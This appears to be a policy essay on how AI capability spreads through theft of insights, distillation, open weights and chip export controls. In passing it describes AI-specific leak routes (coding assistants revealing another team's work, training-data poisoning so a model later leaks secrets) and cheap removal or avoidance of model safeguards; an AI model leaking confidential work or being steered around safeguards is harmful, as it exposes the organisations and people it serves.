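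Tacit knowledge also becomes less important as people build it into tools. Dennis cites the polymerase chain reaction, a method of copying DNA that once worked only for a technician with "golden hands". Laboratories now buy a machine that does it. The same has happened in much of AI, and a student can now use free software to train a small language model with methods that only specialists understood a few years ago. The skills that remain scarce are those at the frontier, which nobody has built into tools yet.

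### A kilobyte and two terabytes

Knowledge that researchers can write down has a different weakness, its small size. In *Security Forecast*, an April 2025 supplement to the scenario *AI 2027*, Dean (2025) estimated that a spy would need to take about 1 kilobyte a month to keep up with a leading company's key ideas, compared with 2 TB for its weights. The kilobyte is a tenth of the 10 kilobytes that Dean supposes would hold the month's most important information. One kilobyte is around 170 words of English, which a person can say aloud in little more than a minute.

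Dean puts the difference at about a million-fold, but the two figures are two billion times apart. The larger gap strengthens the point that limiting outgoing bandwidth, which can delay the theft of weights for days, is useless against the theft of ideas. The kilobyte figure is an assumption that nobody has measured. Some ideas fit in a sentence, while others make sense only alongside tens of thousands of lines of code.

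Dean also estimated that about 1,000 employees of the leading American company had broad access to such ideas and could probably reproduce them from memory. If each of n people leaks with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that at least one does is

1 − (1 − p)^n.

Dean guesses that 0.5 percent of the people who know a company's secrets might be compromised, roughly the rate of spying among the Manhattan Project's most important staff. At that rate, a leak is more than 99 percent likely if 1,000 people know, 63 percent likely if 200 do, and 10 percent likely if 20 do. A company can therefore greatly reduce the risk by telling fewer people, but only if it cuts the number drastically.

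### RAND's 44 routes

RAND's July 2026 study of algorithmic insights extends its earlier work on protecting weights. An algorithmic insight is a technique or design knowledge that yields a better model from the same compute. In May 2025, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues held a workshop in San Francisco with 20 specialists in AI research and security, half of whom took part remotely. The specialists judged which kinds of attack each class of attacker could carry out, and whether a given set of defences would stop them. The team turned the answers into scores, looked for gaps between attack and defence, and used them to define five security levels for insights. It also searched the literature for real cases and asked for comments on a draft.

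The study lists 44 routes by which an insight could get out, in nine categories.

| Category | Routes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Running unauthorised code | 3 | Attacking software that nobody has updated |
| Compromising credentials | 3 | Tricking an employee into revealing a password |
| Undermining access controls | 2 | Exploiting a flaw in the login system |
| Bypassing access controls | 2 | Finding a second, less secure copy |
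| Attacks specific to AI | 5 | Getting a coding assistant to reveal another team's work |
| Human intelligence | 7 | Bribing an employee |
| Access to data or networks | 9 | Eavesdropping on a meeting |
| Physical access | 9 | Reading a laptop over its owner's shoulder |
| Supply chain | 4 | Tampering with code that the company installs |

Most of these threats also apply to weights, but six are new: surveillance from outside a building, surveillance from inside it, reading over shoulders, former employees, drawing secrets out in conversation, and poisoning training data so that a model later leaks information. A glance at a screen could be at most a first step in stealing terabytes of weights, but it may be enough to steal an insight.

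The specialists worried most about people. They rated several routes as feasible even for an amateur with $1,000, including former employees, exposed passwords and badly configured systems, because these depend more on the defender's mistakes than on the attacker's skill.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues find insights harder to protect than weights, partly because a company can keep weights on a few guarded servers, whereas an insight also exists in code, documents, messages and researchers' heads. Engineers have to know about a technique to use it. Some of the most important ideas are also among the shortest, so they can leak easily. Workshop participants thought that the attention mechanism, the core of nearly all current language models, could have leaked through a casual conversation at a party.

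The study's main remedy is compartmentalisation, dividing research so that few people know all of it. At the second level, staff informally share details only with those who need them. At the fourth, companies would restrict foreign travel, make employees report relationships and let them work remotely only from approved places. At the fifth, nobody could belong to more than one of the most sensitive compartments, and some researchers might live on site. The specialists disagreed about whether such measures were worthwhile. General Groves imposed similar rules on the Manhattan Project, but Fuchs still passed the bomb's design to the Soviet Union.

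The study draws on the opinions of twenty people, so it can't show how often spies use any of these routes, and it does not estimate the damage from a particular loss. It does explain why the damage would vary so much. Someone who steals weights can use them at once, while someone who steals a training method needs chips, data and engineers to use it. For a thief who has those, the method may be worth more than the model, because it improves every later model too. The study's example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, the technique that made chatbots helpful. A rival who had stolen it before publication would not have gained a working model, but could have improved every language model it trained from then on.

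### Who has the know-how, and can they leave?

The think tank MacroPolo traced researchers who had papers at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, in 2022. Among the top fifth, 42 percent worked in the United States and 28 percent in China, but 47 percent had taken their first degree in China and only 18 percent in the United States. American laboratories therefore depended heavily on people who could have worked for a competitor. China depends less on returning emigrants than it once did. In 2025, Hoover Institution researchers examined about 200 DeepSeek authors and found that more than half had trained and worked only in China.

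Researchers move easily between companies in the United States. California, where most of the leading companies are based, does not enforce most agreements that bar employees from joining a competitor. In June 2025 Sam Altman said that Meta had offered OpenAI staff signing bonuses of $100 million, and The New York Times reported that Meta offered one 24-year-old researcher about $250 million over four years. Meta also paid $14.3 billion for 49 percent of the data company Scale AI and hired Scale's founder to run its new AI laboratory.

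Such offers look less absurd when compared with a computing bill than with an ordinary salary. Anthropic's spending was nearly $10 billion a quarter, so a researcher whose choices made it 1 percent more effective would have been worth about $100 million in three months. High pay is also evidence that know-how is hard to get in other ways. If a company could learn everything useful from published papers, it would have little reason to bid so much for the people who wrote them.

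The Chinese authorities have tried to keep their AI experts at home. The Wall Street Journal reported in early 2025 that officials had told leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid visiting the United States, partly for fear that they would reveal confidential information. The Information reported soon afterwards that some DeepSeek employees had been required to hand in their passports. Governments restricted nuclear scientists much more tightly, although the Manhattan Project's scientists were free to leave after the war, and many did.

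### The conviction of Linwei Ding

The best-documented theft of AI know-how was by Linwei Ding, who joined Google as a software engineer in 2019. From May 2022 he copied confidential files to a personal account on Google's own cloud service. The files described Google's custom AI chips, the hardware that connects them, and the software that makes thousands of them work as one supercomputer, according to Business Today's *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup* (2026). Prosecutors presented evidence involving more than 2,000 pages. While still at Google, Ding discussed becoming chief technology officer of one Chinese company and founded another, Zhisuan. He told investors he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology, according to VOA Chinese's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade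 Secrets* (2026).

A jury convicted Ding in January 2026 on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. In August the judge, Vince Chhabria, threw out the espionage convictions because prosecutors had not proved that Ding meant to benefit the Chinese government or knew that he would (Reuters, *Ex-Google engineer's conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned*, 2026). In his ruling, Chhabria called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble" (Law360, *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*). On 1 September he sentenced Ding to a year less a day in prison and ordered him to pay nearly $190,000 in restitution and a $2,500 fine (Miller, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*, 2026). Ding is appealing. In October the State Department imposed sanctions on Zhisuan and four entities connected with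 MiraclePlus, a Chinese start-up investor.

Ding took no weights, and a company with all his files would still have needed the chips, the networking equipment and engineers who understood the design. Khan's centrifuge drawings likewise needed years of work before they produced anything. Ding's case is more worrying as evidence about security because, if the judge's description is right, even a feeble thief could collect secrets from one of the world's most experienced technology companies for a year.

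### Fast followers and expensive failures

Followers are not years behind, which suggests that know-how is not very hard to acquire. OpenAI showed its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024 without explaining how the model was trained. Four months later, DeepSeek released R1, a comparable model, and published its method. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite reasoning models as an idea that outsiders could easily notice and reverse-engineer. Knowing that something works makes it much easier to learn how to do it, as it did for Soviet physicists after Hiroshima.

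DeepSeek's success cost more than people first thought. The $5.6 million it reported spending on V3, the model that preceded R1, covered only the final training run and not the earlier research and experiments. Analysts cited in the RAND study put its total hardware spending at well over $500 million. DeepSeek had built its own pipeline before it could use other people's ideas.

Some richer companies have done worse. Meta had one of the world's largest stocks of AI chips when it released Llama 4 in April 2025, but the models disappointed many developers, and within months Meta was making its extraordinary pay offers. Amazon is one of the five companies that own most of the world's AI computing power, yet on Raschka's index its best open-weight model, Ergo, was three months further behind the frontier than the best from Moonshot, which has far fewer chips. If know-how spread to everyone within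 months, Amazon's money and chips should have put it ahead.

Both patterns have other explanations. Amazon rents out much of its capacity and may not have given Ergo its best people or its largest cluster. Followers may be learning from leaders' models through distillation, which would let them keep up without understanding how the leaders trained those models. Even so, the evidence fits the view that single ideas spread more easily than the ability to combine them. An idea can spread in a conversation or a paper, but it takes years to build a team that can choose among hundreds of ideas, make them work together on 100,000 chips and notice when a result is wrong. Even a company with plenty of money may lack such a team.

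That would also explain why the best followers have stayed a few months behind the leaders. They can copy what has worked, but they wait for someone else to find it. A thief with a strong team of its own could probably learn quickly from a stolen model, but without such a team it would gain little beyond the model as it was when stolen.

### When the model does the research

Until now, when one laboratory employed a researcher, others could not use that person's skill, because a person can work for only one laboratory at a time. If a model acquires that skill, anyone who copies the weights copies the skill too.

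A company that trains a model on its own code, documents and experiment records teaches it some of how the company builds models, even if no one intends it to. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues want companies to control the use of insights as training data, starting at the second of their five levels, and warn that internal assistants could reveal one team's secrets to another. At the fourth level, they would ban coding assistants that run outside the company's own machines.

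A model might even learn some of what the weapons designer could not put into a textbook. Apprentices learn judgment from thousands of examples, and so does a neural network if the examples have been recorded. Unlike corridor conversations, experiments run by AI agents leave a record, including of failed attempts, so a company that hands more research to agents also accumulates better material for training the next model to do research.

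Automation would also change who holds the secrets. Dean forecast that the leading company would cut access to its newest ideas from about 2,000 employees in 2026 to 200 and then about 100 during 2027, as AI took over more of the research. Spies would have fewer people to bribe, but the weights would contain more of the knowledge that employees used to hold.

A copy of the weights would still lack the private data, the environments and the chips. It would also lack anything the company learned after the model's training ended, including the latest month's ideas, which Dean considers the most worth stealing. A thief with enough chips might not need those ideas for long, since a model that had learned how its developer does research could look for new ones itself.

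## Can capability spread without any theft?

Even if a company keeps its weights secure, a competitor can train its own model on the outputs that customers receive. Some companies also publish their weights. Neither practice has a close nuclear counterpart. A household that buys electricity from a nuclear power station learns nothing about enriching uranium, and no government makes weapons-grade material freely available. The nearest case is probably the reactor Canada supplied to India, which produced the plutonium for India's 1974 test. But a supplier can choose who gets a reactor and require inspections of the fuel.

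### How does one model learn from another?

In distillation, a developer trains one model (the student) on the outputs of another (the teacher). In the original version, which Hinton, Vinyals and Dean described in 2015, the student learns to match the teacher's probabilities, as Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* explains. At each point in a text, the teacher assigns a probability p(v) to every token v that could come next, and the student assigns its own, q(v). Training reduces a loss, which measures how far apart the two are:

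L_match = Σ p(v) × ln(p(v) / q(v)).

The sum runs over all possible tokens, and it is zero when the student's probabilities equal the teacher's.

Commercial services normally send customers text, without the full list of probabilities behind each word. An outsider therefore has to train the student to predict the text itself. If the teacher's next token was y, the loss is

L_text = −ln q(y).

This is the ordinary training loss for a language model, with the teacher's writing in place of human writing. According to Interconnects, "synthetic data" is a better name for most of what people now call distillation.

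Suppose the teacher gives three possible words probabilities of 70, 20 and 10 percent, while the student gives them 40, 40 and 20. The first loss is 0.18, and reducing it adjusts all three of the student's probabilities at once. The second loss depends on which word the teacher wrote. If it was the first word, the loss is 0.92, and the student learns only to make that word more likely. Averaged over many samples, the second loss is also lowest when the student's probabilities match the teacher's, but getting there takes much more text.

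A student model can learn far more from a teacher model's reasoning than from its answers alone. In one experiment in *The Distillation Game* (2026), researchers trained a small open-weight model, Llama-3.2-3B, to solve maths problems. It initially solved less than 1 percent of a set of school-level word problems. Training on questions and answers raised that to 3 percent, while training on full solutions written by three commercial models raised it to between 52 and 55 percent. On a harder set, answers alone raised the score from 1 to 11 percent, and full solutions raised it only to between 12 and 16 percent. A model with 3 billion parameters was probably too small to follow much of the harder reasoning.

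A student model can improve at a subject by training on a teacher's text about something else. *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation* (2026) reports that four student models scored higher on GPQA, a test of advanced science, after training on a teacher's outputs, even when those outputs were only sequences of numbers, though ordinary prose worked better. Anthropic reports a similar finding from its own research in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026). A distilled model could help with dangerous biological or hacking tasks even if the text it learned from contained little about either. A developer therefore can't be sure that keeping a topic out of the teacher's answers will prevent a student from gaining the ability.

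Distillation also fails sometimes. In *Revisiting the Capacity Gap in Chain-of-Thought Distillation from a Practical Perspective* (2026), most student models improved, but on some tasks at least one did worse after distillation than before.

### What the student still needs

A rough calculation shows which part of the cost distillation saves. Suppose a developer has collected 150 million exchanges with a leading model, averaging 1,000 tokens each, and wants to train a student that uses 32 billion parameters at a time, as Kimi K2.6 does. The text comes to 1.5 × 10^11 tokens, so training on it takes

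6 × (3.2 × 10^10) × (1.5 × 10^11) ≈ 2.9 × 10^22 FLOP.

Training the student on 150 billion tokens of the teacher's text would take about 20,000 H100-hours, or $40,000, at the speed and price assumed earlier. The text would cost another $3.75 million if the teacher's owner charged $25 per million tokens. Distillation doesn't reduce the cost of pre-training, in which the student first learns language and general knowledge from ordinary text. Pre-training on 15 trillion tokens would take 100 times as much computation and cost about $4 million, before counting failed runs, staff and experiments.

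Distillation does save much of the later training work. The distiller gets finished reasoning from the teacher model without having to write tasks and graders or spend compute on failed attempts. It can also use the teacher as a grader. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes DeepSeek having Claude score answers for use in reinforcement learning. If the distiller has enough chips, the student model can then continue learning by trial and error, which could in principle take it past the teacher.

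Anthropic argues that collecting and using this material at scale also requires advanced chips. The calculation suggests that training on the text takes little compute, so chips are needed mostly for the base model and the reinforcement learning.

### The accusations against Chinese companies

In September 2026 the US National Security Agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the FBI published a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns*. The agencies say that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai have extracted billions of tokens from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, in millions of exchanges since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's awareness. They call distillation the core of the companies' development strategy. They also call DeepSeek's published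 training cost of $5.6 million misleading, because it omits the cost of the data.

Anthropic has published the most detailed figures. In February 2026 it attributed more than 16 million exchanges to DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax. In June it told US senators that operators affiliated with Alibaba had made more than 28.8 million exchanges between 22 April and 5 June, according to Reuters' *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities*. Anthropic's September report gives higher totals.

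| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges with Claude | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million | 1.6 million |
| Moonshot | May to July | Over 23 million | 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million | 860,000 |
| Z.ai | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 | 20,000 |

These counts are a poor measure of how much a student model learned. Anthropic says Moonshot and DeepSeek passed some of their own customers' requests to Claude and returned Claude's answers, so part of their traffic also served those customers. Alibaba used Claude to help build training environments and research new model designs, which is closer to hiring an engineer than to copying a model. The rise since February may partly reflect better detection. Anthropic also competes with all these companies,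 which could bias its account.

China rejects the accusations. After the advisory appeared, Mao Ning of the foreign ministry told the United States to refrain from "unfounded accusations or smears" and credited China's progress to its own technological strength (ABC News, *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation*, 2026). DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai did not immediately respond to requests for comment. The state-run Global Times quoted Tian Feng, a former head of a research institute at the Chinese company SenseTime, who called distillation a common industry technique and the complaints an attempt to "kick away the ladder" (Chen and Zhang, *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*, 2026). Distillation is common, and Anthropic agrees that it is legitimate in itself. Anthropic objects that these companies did it covertly, through fraudulent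 accounts and against its terms. It later also accused SenseTime of buying records of other people's conversations with Claude.

### How much of China's progress does distillation explain?

The agencies infer from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns that distillation is the core of the Chinese strategy. Those are good evidence of how much the companies wanted the data, but weaker evidence of how much it helped them. The advisory also lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 and Anthropic released Sonnet 4.5 that September, long after the original R1 came out in January. The agencies may mean later versions of DeepSeek's models, but in that case the list does not show how DeepSeek first caught up.

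Outside researchers mostly think that distillation helps but isn't decisive. *Distillation Ain't What It Used To Be* (2026), a researcher's blog post, describes it as an efficient way to start a model reasoning, but "far from being the primary driver of progress" for Chinese laboratories. Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* predicts that losing access would be a temporary setback, worst for independent start-ups and milder for big companies with their own data. Dmitri Alperovitch, a co-founder of the security company CrowdStrike, has called distillation part of the reason for China's rapid progress, according to Just Security.

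There is a case for giving more weight to distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* says many of the most notable innovations, including reasoning models, came from the companies with the most computing power, and that companies with less are unlikely to discover new methods faster. If so, followers have to keep up largely by copying, and a stronger model's outputs are one thing they can copy. Jamestown Foundation's *Chinese Research Details Distillation for Military Use* finds that Chinese papers from 2024 to 2026 show a deliberate effort to acquire the step-by-step reasoning of leading models, which is especially expensive to develop independently.

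American officials have used distillation to argue both that China is a threat and that it cannot win. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the Chinese "can never get ahead of us" because they distil American models. According to a White House memo of April 2026, distilled models do not match the original's full performance, though they may appear to on selected tests. Lebovic (2026), in *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled*, replied that this had recently stopped being reliably true, citing the hacking ability of Z.ai's GLM-5.1. Bessent's argument holds for a model trained only to imitate another, but the Chinese companies also run their own reinforcement learning.

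Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026. With 2.8 trillion parameters, it was by far the largest open-weight model at the time. It ranked third on an independent index, according to *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026). The agencies say Moonshot trained it on a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5. But Fable 5 had come out only the month before K3 was announced, so that data probably entered near the end of training. The data may have improved K3 a good deal, but it could not have supplied the base model, or the skill and chips needed to train a model that size.

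To measure how much distillation helps, someone would have to train the same base model with and without the distilled data. The Chinese companies could do that, but none has published such a comparison. On present evidence, distillation probably explains part of why the best followers are only months behind, but little of why they can build large models at all.

It is also getting harder to tell which models were trained on the outputs of which others. A published model can be a better teacher than a closed one because developers can use its full probabilities as well as its text. Lambert, in *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*, expects more developers to use open models as teachers, which would weaken the claim that open models are merely distilled copies of Claude or GPT. The American laboratory Thinking Machines used text from Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 in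 an early stage of fine-tuning its own model, Inkling, according to *America's Open-Model Paradox* by the venture capital firm Sequoia Capital. Sequoia notes that this was legal, whereas the terms of GPT and Claude prohibit equivalent use.

### American training data for sale

Chinese companies also buy some of what they need openly. On 20 November 2026, the House of Representatives' homeland security committee and its select committee on China published the results of a seven-month investigation into Chinese AI models. They reported that American firms are helping to supply the data that trains those models.

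*America Must Protect Its Training Data* (Dagher, 2026) describes how American companies sell AI training material to Chinese laboratories. Companies such as Surge AI, Mercor and Scale AI build training environments, including simulated workplaces in which AI agents practise jobs. A realistic copy of an office messaging system costs about $300,000. China's six leading laboratories reportedly spend more than $500 million a year with American data companies, and almost no American law covers the sales. The analysis firm SemiAnalysis wrote that Surge's training environments played a huge part in improving Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking and Z.ai's GLM-4.6.

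A vendor can sell the same environment to many laboratories. Laboratories pay four or five times as much to be the only buyer, which suggests that they expect rivals would benefit from it too.

Dagher wants the government to extend an existing ban on selling Americans' bulk personal data to China so that it also covers custom training data. The vendors of this data have only a handful of large customers, so the rule would be easier to enforce than one covering millions of chatbot users. Its effect would depend on how quickly China could build its own data industry. Nathan Lambert, who visited most of the leading Chinese laboratories in spring 2026, found that almost no such industry existed there. Interconnected expects one to appear if there is demand, because the business has low margins and is easy to enter.

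### Why do Chinese companies give their models away?

Publishing weights spreads capability more directly than distillation, because recipients get the model itself and don't have to train another to imitate it. The Chinese companies behind most of the best open-weight models publish them partly for commercial reasons. *Two Loops* (2026), by the USCC, a commission that advises Congress on China, says permissive licences and low prices have sped up the adoption of Chinese AI worldwide and helped Chinese laboratories improve one another's work. It warns that American companies could keep a narrow lead in capability and still lose the power to set technical standards. Publishing also suits a company short of chips, since users supply the computers that run the model.

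The House Homeland Security Committee also sees a state strategy. China's State Council has called for an open-source AI ecosystem with "international influence", and researchers at a state academy have written about combining cheap exports with lasting dependence on Chinese technology. State funds and subsidised computing help developers bear heavy losses. Some new licences require large commercial users to negotiate separate terms, and the committee takes this as a sign that the companies have begun to charge for that dependence. Both explanations can be true, because a start-up can publish a model to win customers while the government supports it for other reasons.

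Nobody has a good count of how many American companies use these models. The House committees conclude that use is already wide but hard to track, and they examined only three companies as illustrations: Airbnb, the delivery company DoorDash, and Anysphere, which makes the programming tool Cursor. Airbnb runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen on computers in the United States, including an assistant that handles about 80,000 interactions a day, according to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026). In the parts of the report that Bot Mutiny reviewed, the committees did not accuse any of the three of breaking the law. *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) reports that none of them immediately responded to a request for comment. Airbnb had earlier said publicly that it relied on Qwen because it was "fast and cheap".

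### Should governments restrict open weights?

The main argument for restriction is that publication is irreversible and safeguards are easy to remove. The House committees say a few thousand dollars of computing is enough to strip GLM-5.3's safeguards. They also cite breaches at several of South Korea's largest banks in September and October 2026, in which the attacker reportedly used a DeepSeek model to run a hacking tool. Their other main worry is dependence on Chinese models, which they compare with Huawei's telephone equipment. That equipment spread through American networks because it was cheap, and Congress later funded a $5 billion programme to replace it.

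Gomes (2026), in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, argues that restricting open models could make matters worse. Demand would move to informal suppliers and unaudited foreign services, and poorer countries would depend more on a few foreign companies. Only 39 countries host public cloud data centres, and only 30 of those offer AI chips, so a small open model on an ordinary server may be the only AI that a government elsewhere can control. Gomes adds that closed models are vulnerable too, since researchers used OpenAI's own customisation service to remove the safeguards from one of its models for less than 20 cents. This point is weaker than it looks, because OpenAI can monitor or close that service, whereas the publisher of an open model can't change the copies that people have already downloaded.

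Much also depends on which government acts. If the United States stopped American developers from publishing weights, it would barely slow the spread of dangerous abilities, because American open models already trail the best Chinese ones. A ban on American companies using Chinese models, which the White House was reportedly considering in summer 2026, would reduce dependence on those models but leave the files available to hackers and foreign armies. Congress has advanced a bill to promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026). That might win back customers, but it would increase the supply of capable open models.

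Chinese companies publish the strongest open models, so restrictions by China would limit proliferation more than anything Washington could do alone. Beijing has reportedly considered limiting foreign access to its most advanced models, though it would have its own reasons for doing so.

### What a perfectly guarded file would not stop

Developers spread some of a model's capability by selling access, and nearly all of it by publishing the weights. Epoch AI puts the average lag between closed and open models at four months. No known theft of weights has shortened that lag, so it could stay much the same even if theft were impossible.

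Companies can make distillation less effective. The three agencies recommend subtly altering the answers given to suspected distillers, and Anthropic now shows customers a summary of Claude's reasoning instead of the full reasoning. Student models in *The Distillation Game* learned less from summaries, but they still learned something. Companies are limited in how much they can degrade their answers, because the useful answers customers pay for also teach a student model the most. In PBS News, Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution compared finding distillers among legitimate users to looking for "needles in an enormous haystack".

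Refusing requests in one dangerous field also helps limit the spread of capability. According to Anthropic, before Z.ai released GLM-5.3, it tried to learn hacking skills from Claude Fable and gave up because of the model's safeguards. It then turned to an older Claude model and to another American company's best model, whose safeguards its staff judged to be weaker. One company's safeguards therefore keep an ability from spreading only if competitors with similar models are equally careful.

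The surest defence against distillation is to keep a model off the market. Anthropic has seen no attempts to distil Mythos Preview or Mythos 5, which the general public cannot use. But a company that sold nothing would struggle to pay for its next training run. A withheld model is also more tempting to spies, so its weights need the strongest protection.

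## Can control of chips slow the spread of AI as fissile-material controls slowed the bomb?

A rival can download an open model or train its own on another model's outputs. Chips cannot be copied this way, so they are the part of AI that governments can most plausibly withhold. Since October 2022, the United States has tried to keep the most advanced chips from China, but it has changed its rules so often that the results partly reflect the policy's inconsistency.

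### Four years of American rules

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued the first rules in October 2022, requiring companies to get a licence to sell China the most advanced AI chips or the equipment to make them. The rules also applied to many goods that foreign companies make with American technology, so Washington can stop a Taiwanese factory from filling a Chinese order. The United States later negotiated similar limits on equipment with Japan and the Netherlands, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025).

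Nvidia soon designed chips that fell just under the limits. The A800 was the restricted A100 with the links between chips slowed from 600 to 400 gigabytes a second. The H800 was a similar version of the H100, and DeepSeek used it for its language model. BIS closed this gap in October 2023 by basing the limits on a chip's total processing performance and its performance per unit of area. Nvidia then offered the H20, which has fewer working cores than the H100 but fast memory, so it is better suited to running models than to training them. In December 2024 BIS restricted high-bandwidth memory too.

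The broadest rule was the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025. Eighteen close US partners could buy chips without a licence, most other countries faced caps on their total computing power, and China, Russia and North Korea could expect a refusal. The rule also restricted exports of the weights of any closed model trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. This would have affected where companies could store their weights, but thieves would have ignored it, and it did not cover open-weight models. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, and BIS formally removed most of it, including the control on weights, in November 2026 (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026).

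Meanwhile the administration began to treat chips partly as something to trade. It stopped unlicensed sales of the H20 in spring 2025, then approved sales in August in return for 15 percent of the proceeds. In December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell China its second-best chip, the H200, also in exchange for a payment to the government, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* (2026).

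The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) sets the conditions for those sales. BIS judges each application on its merits instead of presuming that it should refuse. Sales of a chip to China cannot exceed half the number shipped to American customers. An independent American laboratory must also test a sample before export, so chips made in Taiwan have to enter the United States first. Covington's *US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports* (2026) describes a parallel 25 percent duty on imports of similar chips, which gives the government a share of the sales without taxing exports, which the US Constitution forbids.

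Few chips reached China at first, partly because Beijing also had to approve them. Deliveries were still negligible in July 2026 (Li, 2026, *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal*). In August, China let some in for ByteDance and Tencent. Each company's American licence reportedly covered up to 100,000 chips, most of which had to stay outside mainland China (James, 2026, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*).

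Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion of licensed chips in the quarter that ended on 25 October, then stopped shipping them. Colette Kress, its interim chief executive, did not explain why or say whether the halt was permanent, according to Reuters' *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). If each chip cost about $30,000, Nvidia sold about 80,000 H200s that quarter. H200s have the same peak speed as H100s, so that many could complete a training run the size of Grok 4's in about six months.

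### The rule on rented computing

Until November 2026, a Chinese company that could not import an advanced chip could often rent one in another country. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) now requires a licence to supply chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if the supplier knows that the centre will provide "significant" computing to companies headquartered in China or certain other countries. *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) presents the requirement as bringing remote access into line with the existing limits on shipments.

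The rule took effect on 19 November. It also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, but excludes American companies there. Data centres that already serve Chinese customers above the threshold have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence.

BIS defines "significant" with the same measure of chip performance that it introduced in 2023:

total processing performance (TPP) = trillions of operations per second × bits per operation.

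An H100 performs 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so its TPP is about 15,800. The threshold of 12 million TPP is equivalent to about 760 H100s. Running all year at 40 percent of peak speed, those chips would perform about 9.5 × 10^24 FLOP, so a training run of 10^26 FLOP would take them more than ten years.

The same threshold, equivalent to about 300 of Nvidia's newer GB200s, allows a good deal of inference. On the earlier figures, that many GB200s could run 15,000 agents based on Kimi K2.6, each with 25,000 tokens of text. The threshold is therefore much better suited to preventing frontier training than to preventing the use of finished models.

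A Chinese company might try to stay below the limit by renting a few hundred chips at each of many sites. BIS anticipated this and counts data centres together if their networks let them share work as a single system. Enforcement will depend on whether data-centre operators know who their customers really are, because the rule applies only to suppliers who know about the prohibited use. A customer in Singapore, for example, may be working for a parent company in China.

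### Have the controls slowed China?

The two earlier estimates of China's share of AI computing power measure location and legal ownership, respectively. About 10 percent of the computing power sold since 2022 ended up in China, compared with 72 percent in the United States, while Chinese companies legally owned just over 5 percent of the world total at the end of 2025. The controls probably account for part of the gap between the two countries, but American companies also had more money to spend, so China's share alone is weak evidence of how many chips its companies would have bought without the controls.

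The Congressional Research Service reports that American exports of chipmaking equipment to China rose from $1.4 billion in 2014 to $6.8 billion in 2021, then fell to $5.1 billion in 2022, $4.4 billion in 2023 and $4.2 billion in 2024. Exports in 2024 were 38 percent lower than in 2021, but they still totaled $13.7 billion from 2022 to 2024, not counting sales through other countries. Some Chinese companies, including one that leads China's effort to make high-bandwidth memory, could keep buying because BIS had not blacklisted them.

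A Chinese request in trade talks suggests that the controls do some damage. In August 2025 China reportedly asked the United States to relax the limits on high-bandwidth memory, and it would have had little reason to ask if its own factories could supply enough.

Nobody has published a reliable count of smuggled chips. Introl's *BIS H200 Export Policy Shift*, a data-centre company's blog post, describes a federal case involving $160 million of H100s and H200s, which prosecutors unsealed on the day Trump announced the H200 sales. At $30,000 each, that is about 5,300 chips. Counting smuggled chips would raise Chinese companies' estimated share of AI computing power from just over 5 percent to 8 or 9 percent. Out of a total of 17.1 million H100-equivalents, the difference is 500,000 to 700,000, about a hundred times as many as in that case. If this is even roughly right, smugglers supplied more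 than a third of the AI computing power that Chinese companies owned at the end of 2025.

Reports from Chinese laboratories give the most direct evidence of delay. Unnamed sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) say Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from the usual six months to a year or more if it loses all overseas computing. Z.ai had planned to release its next flagship, GLM-5.5, in November but later hoped to finish it by the end of the year. One source said the new rule could delay it to early 2027 or later.

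As in the earlier formula for repeated theft, a developer's average lag is its lag at release plus half the interval between releases. Moonshot's latest model was about two months behind when it was released. If Moonshot released a model every six months, its average lag would be five months, and if it released one a year, the average would be eight. The average lag would be longer if each model also came out further behind.

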